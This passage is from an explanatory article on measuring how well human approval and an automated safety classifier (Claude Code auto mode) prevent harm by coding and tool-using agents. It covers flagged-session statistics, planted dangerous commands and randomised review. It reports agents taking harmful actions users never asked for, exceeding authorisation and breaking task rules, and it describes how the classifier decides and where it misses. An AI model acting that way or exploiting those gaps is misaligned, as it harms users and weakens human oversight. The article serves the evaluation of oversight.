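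Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the automatic alternative. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands, since a persuasive explanation or hostile text from a web page could get a dangerous action approved. When the classifier blocks something, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

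### Harm in flagged sessions

The published comparison covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 is roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher for manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

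Users chose the mode themselves, probably not at random. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual mode for sensitive work and auto mode for long tasks. A developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all of his own code, but goes back to approving each step when the agent reviews a colleague's work. If many people do this, the agent has more chances to damage something important in manual sessions, even if both kinds of review are equally good. Long tasks have the opposite effect, because they give the agent more time to cause harm in auto mode. We can't tell from the two percentages which effect is larger.

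The restriction to flagged sessions is a bigger problem. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag every harmful session along with some harmless ones.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sessions with serious harm | 1 | 1 |
| Flagged sessions | 16 | 42 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

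These invented numbers reproduce the published percentages without any difference in harm. Auto mode sessions might well attract more flags, because a long session contains more actions that could trigger one. The general relationship is

P(harm | flag) = P(harm) × P(flag | harm) / P(flag).

The published figures are the left side of this equation, but a company choosing a mode needs P(harm). If we swap the flag rates in the table, so that manual sessions have 42 flags per 1,000 and auto mode sessions have 16, the same percentages imply 2.6 harmful manual sessions per 1,000 and 0.4 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then look even better than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

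### Detection bias and random audits

Even those totals would leave P(flag | harm) unknown. Epidemiologists call it detection bias when harm is more likely to be detected in one group than in another. For example, a drug may seem to cause more cancer because its users see their doctors more often and the doctors find more tumours. With an agent, the safety systems might recognise a dangerous command more easily in one mode, or a user who approves each step might notice and report damage sooner.

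A company can estimate the harm it has missed by auditing a random sample of sessions, including ones that nothing flagged. Suppose a company has 100,000 manual sessions, of which 1,600 are flagged and 100 of those contain serious harm. It then audits a random tenth of the other 98,400 and finds 5 harmful sessions. Each represents 10 harmful sessions, so the company estimates that it missed 50 and that the total is 150, or 1.5 per 1,000. This is inverse probability weighting again, with the probability of an audit in place of the probability of an intervention. Because the estimate of missed harm rests on only five sessions, the true rate could be from about 1.2 to 2.2 per 1,000.

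Comparing the two modes takes a larger audit. If the true rates were 1 and 2.6 per 1,000, a company relying only on random audits would need about 11,000 sessions from each mode for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A model can grade that many, but the company should hide the mode from it where possible and have people check a sample of its grades.

Grading errors could make the difference between the modes look smaller or larger than it is. If the grader wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless flagged sessions in both modes and missed nothing, the true shares behind 6.3% and 2.4% would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a much larger ratio. But if the grader makes more of these mistakes in manual sessions, perhaps because it assumes that every approved command ran, it could create a gap where none exists.

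### Sessions that return to manual approval

Anthropic doesn't say how it classed sessions that began in auto mode and returned to manual approval after repeated blocks. These sessions are likely to be unusually risky, since the agent has just attempted three or more actions that the classifier judged dangerous. Counting them as manual sessions would attribute that risk to the manual group.

Suppose 1,000 flagged sessions start in each mode, and 47 in each group contain serious harm. Of the sessions that start in auto mode, 200 return to manual approval, and 28 of those are harmful. An analyst who counts these 200 as manual gets 19 harmful sessions out of 800 for auto mode (2.4%) and 75 out of 1,200 for manual approval (6.3%). These again match the published percentages, even though starting in auto mode made no difference to the rate of serious harm.

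Misclassification probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At the payroll company Gusto, only about 10% of sessions include any block by the classifier, so three in a row must be rarer. Flagged sessions may contain more blocks than most, but if only 40 of the 1,000 returned to manual approval, more than half of those 40 would need to contain serious harm to produce the gap. Misclassification could still widen a real difference. Sorting sessions by their starting mode would avoid the problem, because events during a session can't change that mode.

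### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic also reports a controlled experiment, which is better evidence about the quality of review. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers rejected 143 of them (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts imply the following breakdown.

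| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the rest. Multiplying the two miss rates together assumes that testers and auto mode make unrelated mistakes, so it would slightly underestimate the share of commands that both miss.

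This design removes most of the problems with the flagged sessions. Both kinds of review were tested on identical commands, so users' choice of mode couldn't affect the comparison. The vendor knew where every dangerous command was, so it didn't need flags or a grader to find them.

Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline could reflect who was still being tested, since testers who click through quickly may have been more likely to get the swap late if the vendor didn't choose its timing at random. But the drop is large, and fatigue is a likely cause.

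The experiment doesn't measure an incident rate, because it supplied the dangerous commands itself. In Bouke's terms, it gives evidence about the chance that an attempt takes effect, but not about how often the agent makes one. If 1 session in 1,000 contained a single such command and every command that ran did damage, there would be 1 incident per 1,000 sessions with no review, 0.86 with reviewers like these testers, and 0.11 with auto mode. On those assumptions, the never-intervene rate is nine times the as-reviewed rate in auto mode but close to it in manual mode, so the never-intervene rate is easier to estimate when reviewers are poor.

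I would not rely on those figures for real projects. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and users who are may read more carefully. Real users also interrupt the agent and correct its plans, which can prevent a dangerous command from ever appearing. Harm also depends on whether the agent responds to a block with a safe alternative or another dangerous command. Real mistakes may be harder to recognise than planted ones. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the classifier missed 17%, and with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

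In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant approval prompts, but points out that 11% of the planted commands still got through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### What a full analysis would need

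An analyst with complete logs would first have to choose the review rules to compare. The easiest pair is starting in auto mode and starting in manual mode, with the session in each case continuing as it normally would. Both rules allow later changes of mode, including the automatic return to manual approval. The confounders are then facts known before the session begins, such as the requested task, access to production systems, the user's experience and how well the user knows the code.

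"Stay in manual mode throughout" is a harder rule to evaluate because users can change mode at any time. Anthropic offers a switch to auto mode in some permission prompts and when the user approves a plan. The mode is therefore a treatment that changes over time, and the analyst needs to know what prompted each switch. To estimate the never-intervene rate, the analyst also needs to know what prompted each rejection, interruption and block.

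| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The mode at every step | Shows when a session changed mode or returned to manual approval |
| Each proposed command, and whether it ran | Separates attempts from effects and supplies warning signs |
| Who or what made each decision | Separates a person's choice from a saved rule |
| The user's messages | Contain corrections, and what the classifier read |
| Earlier prompts, rejections and errors | Affect both the reviewer's attention and the risk |
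| Harm found by the same audit in both modes | Limits detection bias |

Claude Code can export part of this. According to Anthropic's description of its event log, each permission decision is recorded with its time, its place in the session, the tool's name, whether the answer was accept or reject, and whether a person or a configured rule gave it. Events also include user and session identifiers, according to Spencer Niemi's guide for the software company Elastic. But Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the text of prompts, replies and commands as off by default. With those settings, a log might show that a user rejected a shell command but not that the command would have deleted a database, so exchangeability would be unlikely to hold.

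A change in the default mode allows another comparison. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, while auto mode remained optional for enterprise customers. An analyst could compare the change in harm across all sessions on the affected plans with the change on enterprise plans over the same weeks. Many users would have switched modes because of the new default rather than their tasks. The comparison assumes that harm would otherwise have followed similar trends in the two groups, and it requires identical audits before and after the change. It becomes harder later, because a newer version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the default for all interactive terminal sessions on recent versions of the software.

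### Long sessions and fixed rules

Even a perfect log may not be enough to estimate the never-intervene rate. Suppose every prompt has a 97% chance of approval, whatever has happened before. The chance that a session has no rejections is then 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%, with 50 prompts and 0.2% with 200. Out of 10,000 sessions with 200 prompts each, about 23 would have no rejections, and each of those would need a weight of 442. If none of the 23 contained an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 12%.

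Positivity holds here in theory, because no choice has a probability of zero, but the data are too sparse to use. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, note that positivity is more likely to fail when treatment can change at many time points. Random assignment alone doesn't solve this problem. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, calculates that a trial assigning treatment by coin flip at ten time points would need nearly 12,000 patients for a 99% chance that every possible sequence appears at least once.

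In practice, the probability of approval varies, which can help by leaving more sessions with no rejection. If half of users approve everything and the other half approve 94% of prompts, the average is still 97%, but half of all 200-prompt sessions have no rejection, and nearly all of those come from the users who approve everything. Their sessions can stand in for those of the careful users only if the log records any differences in risk between the two groups' tasks.

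Counting fewer decisions also helps. Most rejections may concern harmless commands, so a company could study a rule that keeps those rejections and removes only rejections of commands that could do serious damage. If a 200-prompt session contains ten such commands and users reject 3% of them, 74% of sessions have no relevant rejection. If users reject 14%, as the testers did, the share falls to 23%, which is still workable with a large log.

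Fixed rules cause a worse failure, because collecting more sessions of the same kind can't fix it. Every auto mode session with three blocks in a row returns to manual approval or ends, so no log records what happens when automatic review continues past that point. The company can avoid the problem by defining the review rule to include the return to manual approval, but it then learns nothing about the effect of changing the limit.

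The classifier's ordinary blocks raise the same difficulty, because positivity fails wherever it always blocks a certain action in a certain context. But it decides from the user's messages and the agent's actions, so a log that contains both can satisfy exchangeability much better than a log of human decisions, where the reasons often go unrecorded. Human reviewers help with positivity because they let some dangerous commands through.

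### Asking about slightly less intervention

When nobody can estimate the effect of removing review, a company can still ask what would happen if interventions became somewhat less likely. Kennedy's incremental interventions multiply the odds of treatment by a chosen number δ. If reviewers intervene with probability π at some history, the new probability is

q = δπ / (δπ + 1 − π).

With δ = 0.5, a 3% chance of a rejection becomes about 1.5%. A probability of 0 or 1 doesn't change, so the method needs no positivity assumption, although it still needs exchangeability and consistency. The estimate comes from the g-formula, with the new probabilities in place of the reviewers' own.

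The original coding example, with its two reviews, shows how the incident rate depends on δ when both interventions shift together.

| Odds of intervening multiplied by | Incident rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 1 (current practice) | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% |
| 0.25 | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% |
| 0 (never intervene) | 8.6% |

Halving the odds of review adds less than one percentage point to the harm rate, but cutting them from a tenth of their current level to zero adds two. If a company reviewed slightly less and saw little extra harm, that would be weak evidence that it could safely remove its reviewers.

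The bottom row also depends on positivity. If reviewers always intervene in warned tasks, no value of δ changes that, and as δ approaches zero the incident rate approaches 2.6% instead of 8.6%. The 2.6% is correct for the rule "intervene only where reviewers always do", but reporting it as the never-intervene rate would be a serious mistake. For the same reason, an incremental analysis of auto mode can't be used to estimate how much harm the classifier prevents by blocking the actions it always blocks.

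The gain in precision is large for long sessions. In the example with 97% approval and 200 prompts, estimating the never-intervene rate uses only 23 sessions in 10,000, each with a weight of 442. Estimating the effect of halving the odds of a rejection uses every session, and the largest weight is about 21. *Incremental Intervention Effects in Studies with Dropout and Many Timepoints* (2019) extends the method to people who leave a study early, as long as the recorded data account for why they left.

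A modified treatment policy starts from the decision someone would naturally have made and changes it by a stated rule. *Causal Survival Analysis Under Competing Risks Using Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (Díaz, Hoffman and Hejazi, 2022) includes a version that keeps each treatment with probability δ and otherwise cancels it. With δ = 0.5, a random half of interventions would not happen. In the coding example, this raises the incident rate to 5.55%, compared with 4.0% when the odds of intervention are halved, so anyone reporting "half as much intervention" has to specify which of the two they mean.

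Cancelling interventions is easier to explain to a manager than shifting odds, but it brings back part of the positivity problem. If reviewers always step in after a particular history, the rule would cancel half of those interventions, but the log has no examples of what happens without them. Díaz and colleagues also describe rules with a grace period. For an agent, such a rule might require someone to step in by the tenth prompt after a warning and leave earlier decisions to the reviewer. Evaluating this rule requires logged examples of intervention at the tenth prompt, but it doesn't require sessions in which reviewers never responded to a warning.

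Kennedy describes incremental effects as more descriptive than prescriptive, because they start from whatever reviewers currently do. If users already approve 97% of prompts without much thought, making rejections slightly rarer may barely change the harm rate, but that would be little evidence of how much harm attentive reviewers could prevent. Reviewers' unrecorded reasons for stepping in can still bias the estimate, unless the company randomises the interventions themselves.

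## Randomly assigned review of an agent's tool calls

Sawarni and colleagues, at Stanford, randomised which tool calls were reviewed in an experiment published in November 2026. In a tool call, the agent asks a program to carry out an operation, such as cancelling an order. Each time an agent proposed a call, the program flipped a fair coin to decide whether a reviewer would read it before it was carried out. The agent then continued, and its next proposed call got a new flip.

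The reviewer was another language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It saw the agent's instructions, the conversation and the proposed call, but it couldn't look anything up in the database. It could approve the call, replace it with a different one or suggest a question for the customer. A "review" here means checking the call and making any intervention that follows. If checking and approving a call changes nothing, then runs without reviews show what happens when nobody intervenes.

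### What the coin guarantees

Exchangeability holds because a coin flip can't depend on how dangerous a call is, even if the log doesn't show the danger. Positivity holds because every call, however alarming, has a 50% chance of going through unread. Consistency and the absence of interference between runs are still assumptions.

Reviews can still change the rest of the run. If the reviewer corrects a wrong order number, the agent may avoid an error message, finish sooner and propose fewer calls, and so face fewer coin flips. Holding later warning signs fixed would still leave out some of the benefit of review, as it did for the coding agent.

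Grouping runs by the number of reviews they got doesn't allow a fair comparison, even when a coin flip decides whether each tool call is reviewed. A run with three calls has a 1 in 8 chance of getting no review, but a run with ten calls has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The runs without reviews are therefore mostly short, and short runs may be easy tasks.

The design comes from research on phone apps that encourage healthy habits, where it is called a micro-randomised trial. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes an app called HeartSteps, which repeatedly chose at random whether to suggest a short walk. A participant in such a trial may be randomised hundreds or thousands of times. Many of these trials randomise at scheduled times. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) is closer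 to the agent experiment because psychotherapy students got a randomly chosen follow-up activity after each practice session they started, so the number of random choices differed from student to student.

### The effect of one review and the effect of a rule

Sawarni and colleagues estimate the effect of a single review, which statisticians call a blip, and the effect of a whole review rule. At a decision with history *h*, the blip is

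b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h],

where Yₜ(1; π) is the outcome of the run if this call gets a review, Yₜ(0; π) is the outcome if it doesn't, and π is the rule for all later reviews. They calculate it once with the coin deciding all later reviews and once with no later reviews at all. The effect of a whole rule, which they call the policy gain, is the average outcome when the rule applies from start to finish, minus the average outcome when nobody ever reviews anything.

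These numbers can be far apart, as the coding agent example shows. Suppose a fair coin now decides both interventions, and everything else about the agent stays the same.

| Comparison | Incident rate without | Incident rate with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the plan, leave the second intervention to the coin | 5.6% | 3.3% | −2.3 points |
| Correct the plan, never intervene again | 8.6% | 4.8% | −3.8 points |
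| Always intervene at the second look only, compared with never intervening | 8.6% | 2.6% | −6.0 points |

Correcting the plan achieves less when a coin flip determines the second intervention, because that intervention prevents some of the same incidents. The size of the effect therefore depends on the probability of the second intervention. If that probability were 90%, the first intervention would lower the incident rate by only 1.1 points. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, makes the same point about phone prompts that become less effective when they come in quick succession. Two trials that send prompts with different probabilities can both be right even if they find different effects.

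Adding up blips doesn't give the amount by which a rule lowers the incident rate. In the coin-flip data, 30% of tasks have a warning, and the second intervention lowers the incident rate by an average of 4.5 points. Always intervening at the second look lowers it by 6.0 points compared with never intervening, because 40% of tasks have a warning when no plans are corrected.

### Weighting with a known probability

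Weighting works well for the effect of one review when later reviews stay random. Sawarni and colleagues calculate a score for each call:

D = m₁ − m₀ + (A / e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A) / (1 − e))(Y − m₀).

A is 1 if the call got a review and 0 otherwise, *e* is the probability of a review (0.5 here), and Y is 1 if the run succeeded. A statistical model predicts the chance of success with a review (m₁) and without one (m₀). The average of D over a group of calls, such as all order cancellations, estimates the effect of reviewing a call in that group.

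Suppose the predicted chances of success are 0.7 with review and 0.6 without. A reviewed call in a successful run scores 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7, and one in a failed run scores 0.1 − 2 × 0.7 = −1.3. If 70% of reviewed calls are in successful runs, their average score is 0.1, the predicted effect. If the predictions are wrong, the weighted terms correct the error on average. Setting both predictions to zero would still give a valid but less precise estimate.

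That guarantee depends on knowing *e*, which here is a setting in the program. In the zidovudine study, the analysts had to estimate it.

Each run's predictions come from a model fitted to other runs, so that a run can't influence its own predictions. The standard errors are clustered by run.

### Why weighting can't give the never-review rate

In principle, we could use the same data to estimate how often the agent succeeds when nobody reviews its tool calls. On the customer-service benchmark, each agent worked through 228 tasks ten times, for a total of 2,280 runs. If every run had ten coin flips, only 1 in 1,024 runs, or about two of the 2,280, would have no review. Each of those two would get a weight of 1,024, so the estimated success rate could only be around 0%, 50% or 100%.

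A rule such as "review order cancellations and nothing else" has the same problem, because a run can be used only if its coin flips match the rule at every call. As in long Claude Code sessions, positivity holds but almost no runs are left to weight.

If each call had only a 10% chance of being assigned a review, about 35% of ten-call runs, or nearly 800, would have no reviews. But there would also be far fewer reviewed calls for estimating the effect of a review. The lower chance could still be a good choice for a company that mainly wants to know the never-intervene rate.

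### Subtracting the effect of each review

Sawarni and colleagues instead used structural nested models, Robins's first answer to the g-null paradox. The analyst uses g-estimation to estimate the effect of each review, given the history so far, and then removes that effect from the recorded outcomes. We can illustrate the steps with the coding agent's 20,000 tasks, where a coin flip decides both interventions.

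1. Start with the last decision. Warned tasks have an incident rate of 5% with a second intervention and 20% without, so the effect is −15 points. In calm tasks it is zero.
2. Remove that effect by adding 0.15 to the outcome of every warned task that got a second intervention. A single task now has an impossible outcome of 0.15 or 1.15, but the average for these tasks rises from 5% to 20%, which is what it would have been without the intervention.
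3. Go back to the first decision and compare the adjusted outcomes. They average 8.6% without a plan correction and 4.8% with one, so the effect is −3.8 points.
4. Add 0.038 to the outcome of every task with a plan correction. The average over all 20,000 tasks is now 8.6%, the never-intervene rate.

In *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014) call this "blipping down" the treatment effects. The estimate uses every task, whereas weighting would have used only the 5,000 with no intervention.

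For any review rule π that gives a definite answer at each history, the average outcome is

V(π) = E[ Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) × b(Hₜ; π) ],

where π(Hₜ) is 1 if the rule calls for a review and 0 if it doesn't. When the rule and the coin agree, nothing changes. When the coin produced a review that the rule doesn't want, the formula subtracts its effect, and when the rule wants a review that didn't happen, the formula adds one. For the coding agent and the rule "never intervene", the recorded 4.45% rises by 2.25 points for the second interventions and 1.9 points for the plan corrections, which again makes 8.6%.

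Two looks and one warning sign need no equation for the effects. With longer histories, the analyst writes the effect of a review as a weighted sum of features of the history, f(H)·β, where β holds the unknown coefficients. G-estimation chooses β so that

Σ (Aₜ − e) × f(Hₜ) × { Y − Σⱼ Aⱼ f(Hⱼ)·β } = 0,

where the outer sum covers every decision in every run and the inner sum covers that decision and all later ones. The part in curly brackets is the outcome after removing the effects of this review and every later one. If β is right, it behaves on average like the outcome with no reviews from this point on. A coin flip can't predict that outcome, so the two must be uncorrelated. There is one equation per coefficient, and a computer can solve them all at once. Sawarni and colleagues also subtract predictions based on the history, which makes the estimate more precise without changing what it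 estimates.

Naimi and colleagues apply g-estimation to their invented HIV study. The second treatment raises the CD4 count by about 25 in each of the four groups they compare. After subtracting that effect, they find that the first treatment also raises the count by 25. The total effect of 50.0 matches their estimates from the g-formula and from weighting.

### The assumption that replaces the missing runs

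Two runs are too few to show what happens without reviews, so most of the information has to come from the model of the effects. Assigning reviews at random doesn't guarantee the model's assumption that the average effect of reviewing a call depends on the history only through the chosen features, and only in the way the equation allows.

If the analyst of the coding data assumes that neither the first intervention's effect nor the second's varies between tasks, g-estimation estimates that the second intervention lowers the harm rate by 4.5 points and the first by 2.3. It then puts the never-intervene rate at 7.85% instead of the correct 8.6%. Adding a million tasks would narrow the interval but leave the error in place. Weighting would be the better choice here because it doesn't need this assumption and, with only two decisions, a quarter of the tasks have no intervention.

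Qian is sceptical of the approach when there are hundreds of decisions, because both marginal structural models and structural nested models then have more coefficients than the data can support unless the analyst assumes, for example, that only the current state matters. Such assumptions are often unrealistic for human behaviour, and an agent that reads its own long transcript may be no simpler. Qian instead estimates only the effect of changing one decision while the others stay random. That is reasonable for improving a phone app, but a company can't use it to estimate what would happen if it removed its reviewers.

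G-estimation has an advantage over weighting on ordinary logs, where reviewers almost always intervene at some histories. Suppose they intervene 50% of the time at half of all histories and 99% of the time at the other half. By a formula that Vansteelandt and Joffe give for a single decision, even the best weighted estimate of the effect then has nearly seven times the variance of the g-estimate. But that formula assumes that an intervention has the same effect at both kinds of history. If the effects differ, the g-estimate is an average that gives 96% of the weight to the histories where reviewers intervened half the time and only 4% to the risky ones.

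### Where review helped

On τ-bench Retail, which tests agents on serving a shop's simulated customers, review made the smaller agent, GPT-5 nano, more likely to complete its task. The estimated effect was positive both for calls that only read data and for calls that change it. Reviewing order cancellations and changes to the items in an order clearly helped, while the intervals for the effects of reviewing payment changes and catalogue searches included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls made almost no difference on average, but reviewing those that fetched a customer's account details helped.

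Sawarni and colleagues then tested the structural nested model by running GPT-5 nano 456 times under each of nine rules. Each rule reviews only one type of call. All nine rules did better than never reviewing, both in the model's estimates and in the direct runs. The direct estimate fell inside the model's 95% interval for eight of the nine rules.

That is about as good as anyone could expect, because the direct runs have sampling error too. If both methods were equally precise and the model exactly right, a direct estimate would fall inside the model's interval about 83% of the time. The nine direct tests took 4,104 runs, while the model used the same 2,280 runs for every rule. The comparison supports the estimated gains more than the never-review rate. If the model put the success rate 5 points too high both with a rule and without any review, the gain would still be right.

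The second benchmark, ToolSandbox, has agents operate a simulated phone and scores each run on how closely it meets the task's requirements. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls to the time and calculation tools raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing calls to one of these tools, which converts a date and time into a single number called a timestamp, raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

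The timestamp result could easily be luck. The analysis covered 49 overlapping groups of calls, and if review had no effect anywhere, we would still expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. Adjusted for 49 comparisons, the timestamp interval would run from about −2.7 to 16.5, which includes zero. Sawarni and colleagues treat such findings as candidates for a new trial with the tool named in advance, which seems right.

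They also ran a coding experiment with the same design. Hostile feedback made an agent more likely to break the rules of its task, and this effect was larger in some situations than in others.

### From task success to rare harm

Neither review experiment measured harm. A few thousand runs are enough to study success, but serious incidents are too rare to study with so few. Suppose review lowers the incident rate from 2 to 1 per 1,000 runs and each run has only one coin flip. A company would need about 47,000 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

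A more immediate outcome would help. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) deals with yes-or-no outcomes measured repeatedly during a trial. For an agent, the outcome could be whether a call did damage within the next few steps. That gives one outcome per call instead of one per run, but misses harm that takes longer to appear.

Subtracting effects is also awkward when harm is rare, because the adjusted rate can fall below zero. Vansteelandt and Joffe describe a version that models ratios instead. In the coding example, a second intervention divides the incident rate of warned tasks by four, so each incident that occurs despite a second intervention would count as four. This suits rare harm as long as some incidents get past the reviewers, but if review prevents every incident of a certain kind, there are none to multiply.

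The reviewer in these experiments was a model, which doesn't get tired the way the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment apparently did. A person who reads a random half of the calls may stay alert longer than one who reads them all, so an effect measured by randomly assigning review might shrink once the company reviews every call.

The agents were also small, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the strongest models may already find these benchmarks easy. Review may matter less for those models, or matter at different moments.

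### Turning a transcript into a list of features

A structural nested model takes a short list of numbers as input, but an agent's history is mostly text, so Sawarni and colleagues chose 24 features by hand for the shop. Sixteen record which tools the proposed call uses. The others include whether an earlier call returned an error, whether an earlier review changed a proposal, and whether the customer had confirmed the request. Each feature has a separate coefficient in each of four phases of a run, which include the period before the agent has identified the customer and the period after it has changed an order.

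Some of these features are crude. A customer counts as having confirmed if an earlier message contains "yes", "confirm", "go ahead" or "proceed", so "please don't go ahead yet" would also count. For the phone, they chose the model's structure after seeing how sparse the data were for some coefficients, and their intervals don't account for that choice.

A poor summary matters less when reviews are randomly assigned than in an ordinary log, because exchangeability doesn't depend on the summary. The summary only has to capture what makes a review more or less useful. Even that isn't necessary for estimating the effect of one review when later reviews are still assigned at random.

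A language model could read the transcript and suggest better features, such as whether the agent has contradicted itself or sounds overconfident. The model should see only the transcript up to the coin flip. If it also reads the ending, it may describe an early step as "confused" because the run later failed, and the feature would then contain information about the outcome.

Sawarni and colleagues suggest testing sets of features on runs that weren't used to choose them. The natural test is to estimate the effect of a review when later reviews are assigned at random, and compare the result with the weighted estimate, which is trustworthy in that case. A set that fails is probably missing something important, but even if a set passes, the model may still be wrong when there are no later reviews, which is the case a company most needs to know about.

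The same kind of reader could also choose when to randomize review. Tool calls are convenient moments for this, but a reviewer may be more useful earlier, when an agent proposes a harmful plan in ordinary text. The reader would have to run live, and its errors would affect which moments the experiment covers.

### Which calls could a coin decide?

The customers in these experiments were simulated, so unreviewed mistakes hurt nobody. A company that randomly assigns review of real work has to count the harm it expects to allow. In the original coding log, reviewers made the second intervention in 80% of warned tasks. Replacing their judgement with a fair coin would have raised the number of incidents from 620 to 890. Few companies could justify 270 more incidents to their customers for the sake of a better estimate.

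A less disruptive design lets reviewers decide when to intervene, then cancels a few of their interventions at random. Reviewers intervened in 3,200 warned tasks with an uncorrected plan, so cancelling 1 in 20 of those interventions would leave 160 tasks alone. This would cause about 24 extra incidents if reviewers are no better at spotting danger than they appear from the log. It would also show what happens without intervention in the tasks that reviewers thought most dangerous, which no analysis of the original log can do. We could estimate the incident rate in those tasks to within about 6 percentage points, and so the never-intervene rate to within about 2. But if a cancelled intervention led to a customer being injured, somebody would have to explain to them that a reviewer saw the problem and a computer overruled the reviewer.

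Randomly assigning review is easier to defend where the company currently reviews nothing. Many users of Claude Code already let it run most shell commands without asking. Sending a random half of those commands to a reviewer would not reduce anyone's protection, and the company could use the other half to measure what happens without review. Random assignment is also easier to defend when mistakes are easy to undo, as with a draft message or an edit to a separate copy of the code. The company would still have to record the damage before repairing it, or the trial would underestimate the harm from unreviewed work.

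Some calls should never be randomised. HeartSteps did not randomise while a participant was driving, because a notification could cause an accident. Qian and colleagues point out that the results then apply only to apps that also stay silent while people drive. For an agent, the safe default is to review, so reviewers always check a call that could wipe a production database. The trial can then estimate the incident rate under the rule "review these calls and nothing else", but not the rate if reviewers never intervened.

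The company has to list these calls before the trial starts, and the program has to identify them before it flips the coin. If people could override the coin whenever a call looked dangerous, the unreviewed calls would again be the safer ones. An analyst could still compare calls by how the coin landed, whether or not people followed the result. Vansteelandt and Joffe explain how to use the coin flip as an "instrument", meaning something that affects harm only by making a review more likely. That method gives less precise estimates and relies more on the model of the effects.

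The calls that are too dangerous to leave unreviewed at random are likely to include those that would do the most harm without review. To learn about them, a company needs somewhere to run them harmlessly, such as a copy of the system restored to a saved state. Using such copies, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* that the same correction can save one run from failure and cause another to fail.

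## Replaying an agent's run without the intervention

A company can often return a software agent to the moment when a reviewer blocked a command and see what would have happened without the block, which a doctor can't do with a treated patient. It restores the files, the database and the conversation to that moment, runs the command, and lets the same agent continue without reviewers. Unlike randomised review of real work, this harms no customer. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which branches simulated physics experiments in the same way, describes the method in causal terms: the shared past is the history, the change is the treatment, and the two endings are the outcomes with and without it.

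### Samples from the agent instead of fitted equations

Suppose reviewers first intervene in a task at review *k*, when its history is hₖ. The g-formula gives the risk of harm if nobody intervenes from then on as

risk(hₖ) = Σ P(lₖ₊₁ | hₖ, aₖ = 0) × … × P(lₘ | hₘ₋₁, aₘ₋₁ = 0) × P(Y = 1 | hₘ, aₘ = 0),

where the sum runs over every later sequence of warning signs. The parametric g-formula needs a fitted equation for each of these probabilities. In a replay, the agent and its environment produce the next warning sign themselves, then the one after that, until the task ends. With *r* replays, the estimate is simply the share that end in an incident:

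risk(hₖ) ≈ (Y₁ + … + Yᵣ) / *r*.

A replay runs the agent's policy and averages the results, so the analyst needs no equations and no list of warning signs. Reinforcement learning researchers also value policies this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that, under exchangeability, positivity and consistency, the g-formula matches the backward calculation that the field also uses to value a policy.

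Replay also works when reviewers act on reasons the log doesn't record. When the coding agent's reviewers acted on unrecorded danger signs, the g-formula and weighting both gave a never-intervene rate of 8.6% instead of 15.0%. Replay avoids this error because it reruns the tasks in which reviewers intervened, rather than inferring their outcomes from other tasks. Among the 10,000 tasks with an uncorrected plan, replaying the 3,200 warned tasks with a second intervention would produce about 1,280 incidents, and replaying the 600 calm ones about 6. Adding the 214 incidents in tasks without a second intervention gives 1,500, or 15.0%. Replay works even if reviewers intervene in every warned task, because it creates the runs that the log lacks.

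Replaying a run requires the restored state to contain everything that affects what happens next. This is plausible for the agent itself. A language model's next action depends on the text in front of it and on random sampling, so restoring the transcript also restores any misreading of the request. The agent's surroundings are harder to restore.

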